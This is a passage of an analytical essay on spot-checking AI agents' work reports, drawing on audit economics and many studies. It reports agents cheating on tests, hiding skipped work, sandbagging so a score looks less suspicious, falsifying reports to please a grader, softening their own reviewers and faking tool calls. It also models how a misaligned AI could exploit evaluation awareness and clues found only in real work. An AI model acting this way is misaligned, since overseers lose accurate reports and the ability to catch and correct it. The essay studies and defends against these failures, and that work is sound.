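People who are inspected learn where inspectors don't go, as the Chilean fish sellers did. To see whether cheating would move similarly, Ghosh gave the agent a second command line and falsely described it as private and unrecorded. With this option the agent cheated on 4 tasks out of 60, compared with 6 when it had only the notice about recording and 24 when it had neither. It wrote none of the four cheats through the private command line. The experiment could reliably detect a full return to the original rate of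 cheating, but would probably have missed a return half that size. Each session also started afresh, so the agent could not learn from past inspections.

The agent needs to be told of the audit from the start. In the first of Ghosh's main studies, the agent typically cheated at its fourth step, and in 16 of 55 cases it wrote the cheat before running any test.

#### What the agents reported

Sessions normally ended without a report. In 52 cheats by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the models never mentioned the special case in anything they wrote during the task. Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the agent had changed and what the user should know. All 52 reports disclosed the cheat, as did three from Claude Haiku 5.5.

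Another 40 runs with Sonnet 5.5 required a written report from the start, and in half of them the instructions said that a reviewer would read it. In five runs, before running the tests, the agent wrote that they had passed. The tests then failed, and the agent corrected all five reports before finishing. No final report falsely claimed success, with or without the notice, so there were no false claims for the notice to reduce.

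The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested were much less candid about skipped files, although their prompt asked how they had scoped the review. A special case may be easier to report because it is a single recent act, while an accurate account of coverage requires tracking hundreds of files. These experiments do not show whether an audit notice would make such an account more truthful. In the nearest evidence, Guo and colleagues found that a plain instruction to report problems, which also did not mention an auditor, cut one model's rate of concealment by more than half.

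Oversight can also affect models differently. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had AI agents set prices for two competing firms while a simulated regulator logged their prices, asked for a revision or vetoed them. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and requests for revision brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above that level under all three forms of oversight, and in its notes it treated the regulator's cap as a limit to stay just below. Agents' public justifications could hide strategies that appeared in their private notes, so a developer who read only the justifications might overestimate how well the oversight was working.

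### Recognising a test

A model may detect that someone is checking it even if nobody tells it. This ability, called evaluation awareness, matters because a model that behaves well only during tests will look safer than it is.

The blackmail experiment included a condition in which the instructions described the scenario as a behavioural evaluation. Opus 4 behaved much as before and R1 did somewhat less harm, while Sonnet 4's rate of harmful behaviour fell to about its level under a high audit probability. Any test that Sonnet 4 recognised could therefore have understated how often it would behave harmfully in real use.

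In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that language models often know when someone is evaluating them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects more recent signs of this. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's preference and a user's as a test, and submitted code in the style the user preferred. In a case Anthropic documented, Claude Mythos gained access to answers it was not supposed to see, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

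Models don't always put this awareness into words. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled episodes. These signs appeared even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

Realistic tests are harder to recognise. Other researchers asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to tell simulated coding sessions from real ones, and the models did little better than guessing. In Ghosh's study, only 1 of 930 transcripts contained a remark that the task looked like a test. But the transcripts did not include the models' private reasoning, so some models may have recognised the test without showing it.

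An audit can be greatly weakened even if the agent recognises only some of the tests. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 1,000 sessions are planted tests, and that it recognises 80 of them and never mistakes real work for a test. Of the 920 sessions that look ordinary to it, only 20 are tests. The chance of an audit is 10 percent overall but about 2 percent in those 920. This problem is smaller when an auditor picks from real sessions after they have ended, because the work then contains no clue about which ones the auditor will choose.

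### A game between a model and its auditor

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A penalty can therefore change behaviour even if the model never reasons about getting caught.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when the auditor is also a model in training. A solver answers questions, honestly or not, and the auditor decides whether to check. Economists call this an inspection game, in which each side's best choice depends on how often the other cheats or checks.

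The solver earns r_A for an honest answer, and also for a dishonest one that nobody checks. If the auditor catches a dishonest answer, the solver gets r_M instead, which is usually negative. A dishonest answer also brings an extra gain, Ω, whether or not anyone checks it. This gain might come from earlier training that rewarded persuasive answers even when they were wrong.

If the auditor checks a share *a* of answers, dishonesty brings the solver Ω and costs it *a* × (r_A − r_M) on average. The two are equal when

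*a* = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

This is the basic deterrence condition with an equals sign and perfect detection. Here, r_A − r_M is everything the solver loses if caught.

The auditor earns r_catch for catching a dishonest answer and loses r_fp for checking an honest one. Every audit also costs it r_audit. If a share *h* of answers is honest, an audit is worth (1 − *h*) × r_catch − *h* × r_fp − r_audit on average. Auditing and not auditing are equally good when this is zero, which gives

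*h* = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

The two formulas describe the game's equilibrium, the point at which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. The table gives three examples, all with Ω = 1, r_A = 1, r_audit = 1 and r_fp = 2.

| Solver's reward if caught (r_M) | Auditor's reward for a catch (r_catch) | Audit rate | Honesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10 | 25% | 75% |
| −7 | 10 | 12.5% | 75% |
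| −3 | 20 | 25% | 86% |

Making the penalty r_M harsher, from −3 to −7, halves the audit rate but leaves honesty unchanged. If the auditor kept checking 25 percent of answers, the harsher penalty would make honesty the better choice every time. The auditor would then lose reward on every check and catch nothing, so it would check less. Once it checked only 12.5 percent of answers, dishonesty would again be as good as honesty. Raising honesty requires changing the auditor's rewards, for example by increasing its reward for a catch or reducing the reward it loses on each audit.

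This result depends on the auditor being free to check less often. A developer can instead fix the rate of random checks, much as Brazil's audit agency committed itself to public lotteries. At a fixed rate of 25 percent, the harsher penalty would deter the solver in this model. The warning applies mainly to developers who train an auditor to decide when a check is worthwhile.

Agarwal and colleagues also show that training generally doesn't settle at the equilibrium. The solver and auditor change gradually, so heavy auditing can make the solver more honest, after which auditing declines and dishonesty returns. The formulas explain the pressures on the two models but don't predict the rates a real training run would reach.

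#### Changing the rewards during training

Agarwal and colleagues used a separate program to change the rewards during training, to keep honesty high without constant auditing. After each round, the program chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had given the best results and occasionally trying others.

The researchers tested the method with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver either wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor could then write a test designed to expose a bug. The researchers counted it as a hallucination when the solver submitted wrong code instead of declining.

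With the changing rewards, the hallucination rate fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent over 80 rounds. This was 52 percent lower than the final rate of the best alternative, which used a fixed set of rewards and ended at 59.8 percent. Training the solver without a learning auditor left the rate at 62.2 percent.

On 400 tasks from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the new model's hallucination rate was 56.8 percent, compared with 84 percent for a model trained with a fixed reward for correctness. But the new model declined more tasks and solved fewer overall. That trade might suit a user who can give declined tasks to someone else, but it would not suit one who needs as many working programs as possible.

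The researchers trained each version only once, so another run might give a different result. They also did not vary the penalty while holding everything else fixed, which would have tested the equilibrium's most surprising prediction. Wrong code is not necessarily a false report, though honest reporting includes admitting that a task is too difficult.

### Frequent small penalties or rare large ones

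Becker's arithmetic implies that a rare, severe penalty can deter as well as a frequent, mild one. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this while training a small chat model in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026). A separate reward model scored the chat model's answers imperfectly, so an answer could score well without being good. In a random share of cases, the researchers replaced that score with a more reliable one and penalized the chat model if the original score had been much too high.

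The researchers changed the audit probability and the size of the fine together, keeping the product of the two at 1. Judge models then compared the trained model's answers with its answers before this training. The table shows how often the judges preferred the trained model's answers.

| Audit probability | Size of fine | Preferred to the earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
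| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

The full analysis, which also includes a 5 percent audit rate, estimates a gain of 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit probability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Frequent audits with mild fines therefore worked better than rare audits with huge fines, as people with judicial experience would expect, but possibly for a different reason. When fines are rare and huge, a few answers dominate the adjustments to the model, which makes training erratic. More frequent audits also expose the model to the reliable score more often, but the researchers found that this explains little of the gain, since replacing the score without a fine in 5 percent of cases raised the preference rate by only 1.4 points.

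Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a set amount. These targeted audits improved quality about as much per audit as random ones. The results showed a faint sign that the model had learned to keep the disagreement just under the threshold. About 3.7 percent more answers than expected fell just below it, compared with 0.1 percent more under random audits, but the difference could be chance. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the far larger models that work as agents.

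### When the report determines what gets checked

An auditor with little time may concentrate on the most important claims in a report. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that this can reward a model for leaving things out. In their set-up, a model answers a question and then rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input influenced the answer. A verifier checks a rating by changing that part several times and measuring the share of these changes that alter the answer. The model loses points according to the square of the difference between its rating and that share.

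Suppose changing one fact alters the answer half the time, so the honest rating is 0.5. When the verifier checks that rating with three trials, the measured share cannot be exactly one half, so the honest rating loses 0.25/3, or about 0.083 points, on average. If the verifier checks facts in proportion to their ratings, it never checks a fact rated 0, so the model does better by giving the fact a 0 and thereby claiming that it did not matter.

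The researchers calculated the best strategy for a simulated agent whose only goal was a high score. Under that strategy, the agent rated 36.9 percent of the facts as having no influence when they had some. A bonus for reporting more facts led it to exaggerate their influence instead. When the chance of a check did not depend on the rating, it rated every fact truthfully. Spreading 10 percent of the checks evenly over all the facts, regardless of rating, restored truthful ratings for about 98 percent of the facts.

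Spreading 10 percent of the checks evenly will not always be enough to make rating truthfully beat rating everything 0. With five facts, two of which matter, and three trials per check, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a required share of about 9 percent if each of the two facts changes the answer 90 percent of the time. If they change it only half the time, the required share is about 45 percent, because three trials then measure the effect much less reliably.

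Five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families followed these incentives almost perfectly when a table showed the expected reward for each choice, but picking the largest number takes little strategic skill. When the researchers described only the auditing rule, the models adapted much less. In repeated rounds with feedback, the models' choices moved in the predicted direction.

The experiment concerned explanations of answers, but a similar problem could arise with work reports. An agent that makes more claims gives an automatic checker more chances to raise a false alarm. If the checker examines only those claims, training against it could favour short, vague reports that don't mention skipped work. Some checks would need to start from what the task required, such as the list of files the agent was supposed to read.

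### Learning what the grader rewards

Training can also teach a model to seek the auditor's approval instead of the truth. If the auditor rewards honesty, both motives produce the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader. They call the tendency to follow the grader's preferences "reward-seeking".

The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because stating the grader's preference in a prompt might have looked like a test. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

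The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke that promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
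|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. In a test closer to work reports, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report. Here too, the supposed grader had only a slight effect on whether the early version falsified the figures, but a strong effect on whether the late version did.

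Højmark and colleagues examined other explanations for the change, including that later versions were better at absorbing the documents, and found none that could account for it. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. The growth was uneven across tasks. The released o3 also went through safety training, so the percentages do not describe the product that people used.

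A reward-seeking model resembles the offender in Becker's theory more closely than many people do. Højmark and colleagues' late version usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an audit could work well on such a model. But its honesty would be fragile, because it would depend on the model still believing that someone was checking and that the check rewarded the truth.

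Wang and colleagues trained small models with reward models that could not check facts, then asked them about studies, laws and towns that did not exist. Models rewarded for confident detail invented facts in 97 to 100 percent of cases. Those rewarded for signs of diligence did so in 17 to 30 percent, but they left most ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer. If a judge model mistakes a detailed account of checking for actual checking, training against it could teach an agent to write such accounts.

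### Rewarding a separate confession

An agent has little reason to admit a failure if the admission lowers its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that penalty. After its main answer, the model writes a second report, called a confession, that lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and where the model was unsure. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for its answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

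OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI's figure covers all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model had broken instructions in 22 percent of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

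A model could in principle deceive the grader of its confessions too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Faking the solution then earns more reward on average. If lying in the confession also works half the time, but the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than lying. A true confession is easy to verify because the model can point to exactly what it did.

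One experiment tested the argument with a grader that was bad at counting words. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which often fooled the grader. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

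Training did not improve every kind of confession. In a test of whether models deliberately do badly, the model had information that a score above 50 percent would prevent its release. After training, its confessions seemed to get worse. It often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these confessions borderline.

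Most other failures to confess happened because the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. That could seriously limit work reports, because an agent that has lost track of which files it opened cannot confess accurately unless it goes back to the transcript. Another researcher, in a small reproduction with models of around 8 billion parameters, also found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to verify its own work. Those confessions stayed honest under most instructions that discouraged honesty, but not under an explicit attempt to override the model's training.

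Developers would also need to keep the two rewards separate after the experiment ends. Suppose users reject work when the model's confession admits a failure, and the developer later trains the model on which work users accepted. Confessing would then lower the reward for the main task, and training would again encourage the model to hide its failures.

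## Where AI agents differ from the officials in these experiments

Officials are worth comparing with AI agents because both have information about their work that the person reading their report usually lacks. A village committee knew how much rock it had bought, and an agent's context records which files it opened. Both also gain from appearing to have finished, since the committee receives its next instalment and the agent gets a higher score during training. Smyth and colleagues point out that as a task gets harder or more tedious, finishing it takes more effort, while claiming to have finished still takes little.

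Officials and AI agents also both respond to incentives, though people dispute this for AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, considers the objection that penalties work through fear and frustrated desire, and that AI agents have neither. It replies that, for penalties to work, an agent needs only to behave in ways that tend to bring about particular results. Agarwal and colleagues use an even weaker condition. They call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour if training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

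The people audited in these experiments also behaved strategically, so that doesn't set AI agents apart either. Chilean vendors hid their hake, nurses in Rajasthan claimed exempt days, and Puerto Rican mayors behaved better when voters were about to see the accounts. AI agents differ in other important ways, some of which help the auditor.

### What a penalty can be

An official who is caught remembers it and has a job, an election or a reputation to lose. When a deployed model fails an audit, its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, stay the same. Its next session normally starts with no memory of the last one.

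*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which AI agents faced sanctions for crimes. In one study, a single agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a drawback. Anchor is only one agent, and its instructions were unusual, but its case shows that a sanction can fail to deter an agent even when the agent can read it.

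People who find a false report have four main options.

| Response | What changes | Effect on later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the work | Someone redoes the task | None, unless rejections feed into training |
| Withdraw autonomy | The agent gets fewer permissions or closer supervision | Less damage from each false report |
| Retrain the model | The weights | Reaches every later session, but perhaps not every kind of task |
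| Replace the model | The weights, and perhaps the supplier | Depends on the new model |

Rejection takes away the gain from a false report but adds no loss, so *L* in the deterrence condition is zero. The condition becomes *p* × *d* × *G* ≥ *G*, which holds only if auditors check every report and detect every false one. Rejecting bad work is still worthwhile as a way to correct errors, but it can't deter an agent that weighs its chances.

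Legal scholars have looked for stronger penalties for AI agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests cutting an agent's access to communication networks or making it pay for its computing, and argues that an AI with property has something to lose. But it also notes that AI agents lack the "identity friction" that keeps people from escaping sanctions, since people can't easily change their fingerprints and acquaintances. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a punished agent can return under a new ID, while punishing a whole model also punishes instances that did nothing wrong. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) doubts that sanctions would deter agents whose motives may differ greatly from those of people and companies. None of these arguments is based on an experiment with work reports.

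Retraining comes closest to a real penalty, but its effects can be narrow. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI reduced false claims by its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for reporting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, yet their reports misled the reader in 93.6 percent of incomplete file reviews. Such training did not teach them to report skipped files. It may still have helped somewhat, because nobody has tested the same models without it.

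A threat may work better on the company behind the model than on the model itself. *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organisations that run agents. A company's managers remember its last bad audit, and the company can lose customers over the next one, so the deterrence condition applies more naturally to the company than to a single session of its model.

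### One model behind thousands of reports

Each Javanese committee had its own members, so an audit of one village revealed little about the honesty of the next. Thousands of agent sessions can run on the same model weights, so checking some of their reports helps show how reliable the others are. If 80 out of 400 randomly chosen reports from one month are false, the true share of false reports is probably between 16 and 24 percent, whether the model wrote ten thousand reports that month or ten million. A correction to the model also applies to all its later sessions, while a ministry has no way to correct all its officials at once.

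The estimate holds only for the same version of the model, with similar instructions and a similar mix of tasks, so a new release makes the old sample much less useful. In the file reviews, the same model's results varied widely from one job to another.

Agents that share weights can also fail at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1 percent chance of receiving a false security review. If the failures are independent, about ten firms will receive one, and almost certainly no more than thirty. If the failures all depend on one flaw in a shared model, there is a 99 percent chance that no firm receives a false review and a 1 percent chance that every firm does. The average is ten in both cases, but the shared flaw could harm all 1,000 firms at once.

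Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning shared algorithms through a quick analogy with a crop failure. They discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, and doubt that using one algorithm for these makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere. For work reports, failures that coincide across firms matter most when the harms compound, for example when all the firms need the same few specialists to repair the damage. Such failures also have an advantage, because once one flaw is discovered, every user of the model knows where to look.

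### Cheap checks and shared blind spots

Indonesia's auditors cost $335 per village, so checking every project was expensive. A judge model can read every report an agent writes for far less, which raises the audit probability to 1. The chance of catching a false report then depends only on the judge's detection rate.

A second checker helps only if it catches what the first one missed. FaithDetector, the automatic checker from Yang and colleagues, missed about 13 percent of unfaithful claims. If a second checker also missed 13 percent, fewer than 2 percent would get past both if their misses were independent, but 13 percent would still get through if they missed exactly the same claims.

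The evidence on AI models points to something in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. They calculate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for *n* equally correlated judges gives the same answer:

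*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.21) = 10 / 2.89 ≈ 3.5.

With 100 judges, the result is only 4.6, and adding more can never raise it above 4.8. Agreement among a large panel is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

Changing the type of checker may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper models built for scoring, and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of one scoring model's confident errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares models' written verdicts with probes of their internal activity. Pairs of models wrongly agreed on 13.3 percent of false claims with written verdicts and 9.1 percent with probes, because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were still at least as correlated between models, at 0.28 against 0.25 for the written verdicts.

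None of these studies tested checks on work reports. For those, a program can count the files that were opened without interpreting anything. Agents may also weaken the review themselves. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt from April 2026, describes agents that launched their own reviewers with instructions that made the review less critical. Some write-ups convinced a reviewer even though it had explicit instructions to look for the kind of cheating the agent had done.

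### Error, habit or calculation

Becker's offender compares the gain from an offence with the risk of getting caught. Many false work reports show no sign of that comparison. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this ensured that the tables would exist. But the routine it used discarded every database command, because each one began with a comment. The agent found the fault only after the user restarted the program, got the same errors and objected. The prospect of an audit might have prompted the agent to run a test, but the agent could not have admitted a fault it had not found.

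Other false reports may be habits from training, and Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways such a habit could form. Graders may have been unable to tell finished work from work that only looked finished, so training rewarded looking finished. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported, so training never distinguished finishing from claiming to finish, and the two differed only on longer jobs. The researchers did not test either explanation, and neither requires the model to consider whether it will be caught.

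The Redwood Research essay also blames learned habits, along with motivated reasoning, and doubts that the agents were pursuing a coherent hidden goal. The agents often skipped the harder parts of large tasks and claimed to have finished. When Greenblatt asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. This suggests that they already had the information, and someone planning a fraud would be unlikely to give it up so easily. The essay rests mainly on one researcher's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced.

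Motivated reasoning falls between error and calculation. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, found it in agents' written reasoning. Their agents divided up tasks for employees in a simulated company. Two employees privately refused to work with one colleague, and their agents had to keep this confidential while others pressed the agents for reasons. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 41 made false claims, such as that their employee was well prepared for a different task.

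In 20 of those 41 cases, the agent first acknowledged in its reasoning that the claim was false. In 18 of the 20, it then gave reasons to dismiss that doubt, and in 12 it ended up treating the claim as true. Instructing agents never to lie did not reduce false claims, which 30 of 100 agents made with the instruction and 28 without it. But with the instruction, false claims with no acknowledged doubt rose from 9 to 16. This suggests that a warning could suppress an agent's doubts without reducing its false claims, although the numbers are small and these agents were protecting a secret rather than describing their work.

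A developer can estimate the mix of deliberate deception and honest error by questioning the agents. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) asks each agent, once its task is over, whether it said anything it believed to be false at the time. The false claims that agents admit they disbelieved give a lower bound on deliberate deception. The rest give an upper bound on honest error, because some agents will keep lying.

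If most false reports come from error or habit, measuring and correcting them will achieve more than threatening the agent. Penalties during training could still help weaken a habit.

### When good behaviour depends on recognising the check

Suppose one model always reports honestly and another does so only when it recognises a check. Both will pass every check the second model recognises, so a clean record on those checks, however long, doesn't help the auditor tell which model they have.

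Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse what changes if an AI cannot tell a test from the real task. In their mathematical model, an overseer tests an AI *N* times and then decides whether to use it on a real task. The AI either shares the overseer's aims or is misaligned. On the real task, a misaligned AI gains *R* by behaving badly and loses 1 by behaving well. Its payoff is zero in tests, and also zero if it is not deployed.

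The overseer deploys the AI only if it behaves well in every test, and wipes its memory after each one. Since every occasion looks the same, a misaligned AI can only choose one probability *s* of behaving well and apply it throughout. It passes all the tests with probability *s*ᴺ, so its average payoff is

*s*ᴺ × [*R*(1 − *s*) − *s*].

If it always behaves badly, it never gets deployed. If it always behaves well, it gets deployed and then loses 1. It does best by gambling, with

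*s* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

The table shows the results for *R* = 9.

| Number of tests | Chance of behaving well each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 75% | 24% |
| 20 | 86% | 5% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% |

A misaligned AI that recognised the tests would pass every one. If it can't recognise them, adding tests makes it more careful but also gives it more chances to slip. The second effect is always larger, so more tests make the AI more likely to be caught, which Chen and colleagues call screening. The uncertainty also disciplines the AI, so even a misaligned one that passes will usually behave well on the real task.

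Sometimes an overseer can do better by accepting a disciplined but misaligned AI. With *R* = 9, the AI will behave well up to 90 percent of the time in return for deployment. An overseer can get it to behave well almost that often by running many tests and deploying any AI whose pass rate is at least slightly under 90 percent. Unlike screening, this works only if the overseer is committed to the rule. Otherwise, once a misaligned AI seemed good enough to use, the overseer would deploy it whatever its test results, and the AI would have no reason to behave.

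Auditors of an AI also have the advantage that they can wipe its memory, which inspectors could not do to Chilean fish sellers. If the AI remembers its tests, an overseer could still choose the number of tests at random and keep it secret. But if there is a maximum number, an AI that has passed that many knows that the next task is real, and a misaligned one will behave badly. An overseer who foresees this won't deploy an AI they distrust at that point. The same reasoning then rules out deployment after fewer tests, so the scheme fails unless the overseer is committed to it.

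#### What the result assumes

An AI may notice clues that a task is real rather than a test. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still screen out a misaligned AI if every clue it could see also appears in tests with at least some minimum frequency. If a clue appears only in real work, such as a live customer account, the AI can behave well until it sees that clue.

The other assumptions are also demanding. The overseer must be able to simulate the task and judge perfectly whether the AI did it well, and bad behaviour in a test must bring the AI no benefit. The AI must understand the rules and plan consistently. It must also not care which AI replaces it, because an AI that expects a successor with similar goals has less to lose by failing. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because it gives the overseer no way to punish the AI and assumes that a misaligned AI would rather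 not be deployed than behave well. If the AI would rather behave well and be deployed, the overseer can get it to behave well every time.

File reviews come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since a tester can copy a real folder and see from the transcript which files the agent opened. A month-long project is much harder for a tester to fake or judge. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable work may often be the hardest to test this way.

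### How strategic today's false reports are

The agents that misled readers in 80 percent of incomplete file reviews were being tested at the time. A model that reported honestly whenever it recognised a test would have made few false reports, unless it mistook the tests for real work. In the simulated company, some models often remarked that they might be in a test, but Taraz and colleagues found that this did not suppress their deception. Tests can therefore reveal many of the false reports that today's agents make, although agents may make more of them when nobody is checking.

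Some agents conceal things knowingly. In the impossible tasks from Guo and colleagues, for example, some agents logged a failure and then answered anyway. This shows that they knew their answer didn't match what they had logged, but not that they had considered their chances of getting caught.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and tried to hide something. In five, it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

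The catalogue can't include incidents that nobody noticed or that companies didn't disclose, and the most strategic agents would be the most likely to be missing. Most of its cases involve models from spring 2026 or earlier. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems went further and faked tool calls in their transcripts.

The clearest evidence of calculation comes from the versions of o3 without safety training, which kept or broke a promise depending on what they believed the grader rewarded. In tests designed to reveal this tendency, Højmark and colleagues found that the two versions they studied reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

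Today's false work reports look more like error and trained habit than like plans to beat an audit. That could change, since o3 became more sensitive to its grader as training went on. The Redwood Research essay estimated a 70 percent chance that the behaviour it described would be greatly reduced within a year, but predicted that something similar would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

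### Average losses and rare disasters

Olken measured the average share of money missing from a road. An average suits gravel theft because stealing twice as much does roughly twice the damage. The harm from false work reports varies much more from one report to another. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had examined an older version, and the new one had not started to build. If the fix had been meant to close a security hole, the hole would have stayed open while people believed it was closed.

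Suppose 370 of 1,000 reports contain a minor false claim that costs $20 to sort out, and one contains a false security approval that costs $1 million. An audit that halves the number of minor false claims looks like a great success but saves only $3,700. If auditors check a random tenth of the reports, they have a 90 percent chance of missing the false approval.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. An auditor must check about 3,000 reports to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs in one report out of 1,000. If an auditor checks 300 random reports and finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. A trial with 608 villages could detect a fall in average theft, but it could not have shown whether audits prevent something that happens in one village out of 1,000. Officials can cause rare disasters too, such as by approving an unsafe building,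 but the audit experiments mostly studied smaller and more frequent losses.

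## How to design spot checks for agents' work reports

A basic test of any spot check is whether it would find a false report if false reports were common. Suppose that a share *f* of reports is false and that a check detects a false one with probability *d*. Each random check then finds a false report with probability *fd*, and *n* checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of reports are false, checking 59 reports gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one, assuming the checks never miss. If the checks miss half of the false reports, the same chance requires checking 119. The table gives the number of checks for other cases.

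| Share of reports that are false | Every check succeeds | Half succeed | One in five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 7 | 15 | 39 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |

When *fd* is small, the number of checks needed is close to 3/(*fd*). The total number of reports does not matter, provided it is much larger than the sample. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for checking whether companies that host language models run them honestly, uses this fact to limit the amount of checking. If a company cheats on a tenth of requests and a check on one of those requests has only a 1 percent chance of exposing the cheating, about 3,000 random checks give a 95 percent chance of catching the company, even if it handles billions of requests a day.

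### One claim or the whole report

A reviewer can check every claim in a few reports or one claim in each of many. Yang and colleagues scored about six claims per report. Of the 162 reports with unfaithful claims, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. If every report has six claims, and each report in the last group has exactly three unfaithful ones, a claim picked at random from one of these 162 reports has about a one in three chance of being unfaithful.

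A reviewer with time to check 60 claims could check every claim in ten reports and expect to find 3.7 false ones, or check one claim in each of 60 reports and expect to find 7.3. But for each report, the reviewer also has to understand the task and find the relevant part of the transcript. If that takes more than about one and a half times as long as checking a claim, as it probably does for long agent tasks, checking whole reports finds more false claims per hour.

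Bańka and Chudziak tried single-claim checks in their simulation of a trader and a risk manager. When audits covered one random claim out of four, 0.6 percent of approved proposals broke the rules, compared with 1.0 percent when audits covered all four. They conclude that the threat of a spot check deters misreporting throughout the report. I find this weak evidence, because the single-claim audits never caught anything, and in the main experiment bad approvals stayed below 1 percent even with no audits at all.

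Neither method finds what a report leaves out, so some checks should start from the task instead.

The format of a report also affects how much work it takes to check. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent claiming success should state which version of the work the claim covers, the conditions it tested, the record that supports the claim and anything it has not verified. They have not tested whether this helps reviewers make better decisions.

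### Deep checks or quick ones

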